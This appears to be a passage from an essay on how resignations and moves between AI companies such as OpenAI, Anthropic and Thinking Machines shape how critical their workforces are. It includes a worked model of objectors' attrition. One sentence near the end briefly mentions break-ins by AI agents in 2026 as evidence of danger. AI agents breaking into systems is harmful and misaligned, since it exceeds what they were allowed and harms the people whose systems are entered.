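People who leave together can hurt their former employer more by starting a competitor than by taking their skills with them. Anthropic is the clearest example. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. According to Contrary Research, they founded Anthropic in 2021 with several OpenAI colleagues after disagreements over issues that included how to approach safety.

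The OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic would have added only a few people to OpenAI's attrition that year. The larger loss came too late for any measure of departures in 2020 or 2021 to capture. Anthropic grew into a rival, and engineers moved to it from OpenAI far more often than they moved the other way.

Objectors who build a successful company also make it easier for others to leave over ethics, as Anthropic's founders did for people at OpenAI. Before Anthropic existed, a safety researcher who wanted to quit OpenAI might have had to take a much lower salary at a university or a nonprofit. Afterwards, the same researcher could move to a company that paid well and, at least by reputation, took the risks more seriously. Elena, the hypothetical researcher who wouldn't accept a nonprofit's salary, moved to such a rival.

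Other companies founded by former OpenAI leaders have had a harder time keeping people. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI in one week of January 2026. A fourth had already gone to Meta. Meta also hired one of Sutskever's cofounders from Safe Superintelligence.

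The likely reasons, according to Kahn and Goldman, are that the new companies couldn't match the cash that established ones offered, had trouble getting enough AI chips, and had unclear business plans. A former OpenAI researcher told them the departures from Thinking Machines were mostly about money. Lilian Weng, another cofounder, left later in the year because the role was affecting her health, and Axios cited a report that she was rejoining OpenAI. A large company that loses people to a startup may therefore get some of them back if it can pay enough.

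Workers also leave to start companies for reasons that have little to do with ethics. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

Alex Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign over Google's Pentagon deal. If Dean had done so in March, Google would have had to weigh the contract against losing one of its most important researchers. Dean did leave four months after Google signed the deal, but Nolan's account doesn't connect the two events, and Google kept the contract.

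### A less critical workforce

If departures remove an organisation's best critics, as Hirschman warned, its workforce can change a great deal even when attrition hardly moves.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom object to its main product. Each year, 25% of the objectors leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The company replaces everyone who leaves, but only 10% of the new recruits object to the product, because the company's reputation puts off people who would.

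| Year | Objectors at the start | People who leave during the year | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 130 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 135 | 120 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 96 | 114 | 11.4% |

By the end of the fifth year, 84 objectors remain, so their share of the workforce has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Attrition has also fallen because many objectors have already left, though an executive might conclude that staff had become happier with the company. If 70% of objectors would sign a petition, the company would have received 140 signatures at the start and would receive about 59 now.

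This could be another reason a smaller share of Google's staff protested in 2026 than in 2018. Alphabet's workforce more than doubled between the Maven petition and the end of 2025, so more than half of its staff must have joined in between. These newer employees chose a company whose disputes over military work had been in the news for years. Nobody seems to have compared their views with those of the people who left, so the size of this effect is unknown.

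The example assumes that people never change their minds, which makes the decline look more certain than it is. At OpenAI, criticism from staff seems to have continued after the departures of 2024, as researchers were openly criticising company policy two years later. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that these researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Researchers at Anthropic also complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. New evidence of danger, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, can turn contented staff into objectors faster than existing objectors leave.

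When critics resign, the industry loses only those who leave it altogether. If safety-minded researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's workforce becomes less critical and Anthropic's more so. Such moves may be good if the most careful company ends up with the most capable staff, but they leave less careful companies with fewer internal critics.

A company that loses its critics may also lose early warnings. Zhou and Makridis found that employees' ratings fell while financial misconduct was still secret, mainly among older staff, those who worked near headquarters and those likely to be managers. Some of them presumably knew about the misconduct. The ratings also helped the researchers identify offending companies. Using only financial data, their model ranked 62% of those companies among the 25% of companies most likely to be committing misconduct. Adding employee ratings raised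 the share to 85%.

Those percentages could come from a test of as few as 13 companies, in which case the ratings helped catch three more. Still, it makes sense that insiders notice trouble first. If the employees who mind it leave early without explaining why, executives and regulators have fewer people who might tell them about it.

A workforce can also become less critical because a company succeeds. People who joined Anthropic when it was small took a good deal of risk, with few guarantees that its shares would be worth much, while later recruits joined one of the world's most valuable AI companies. On the day its shares began trading, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of its staff were about to become millionaires or even billionaires. Early employees probably hold the most shares, so they can now best afford to leave. If they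 do, and people who came mainly for the pay replace them, Anthropic could lose much of its internal criticism even if nobody resigns over ethics.
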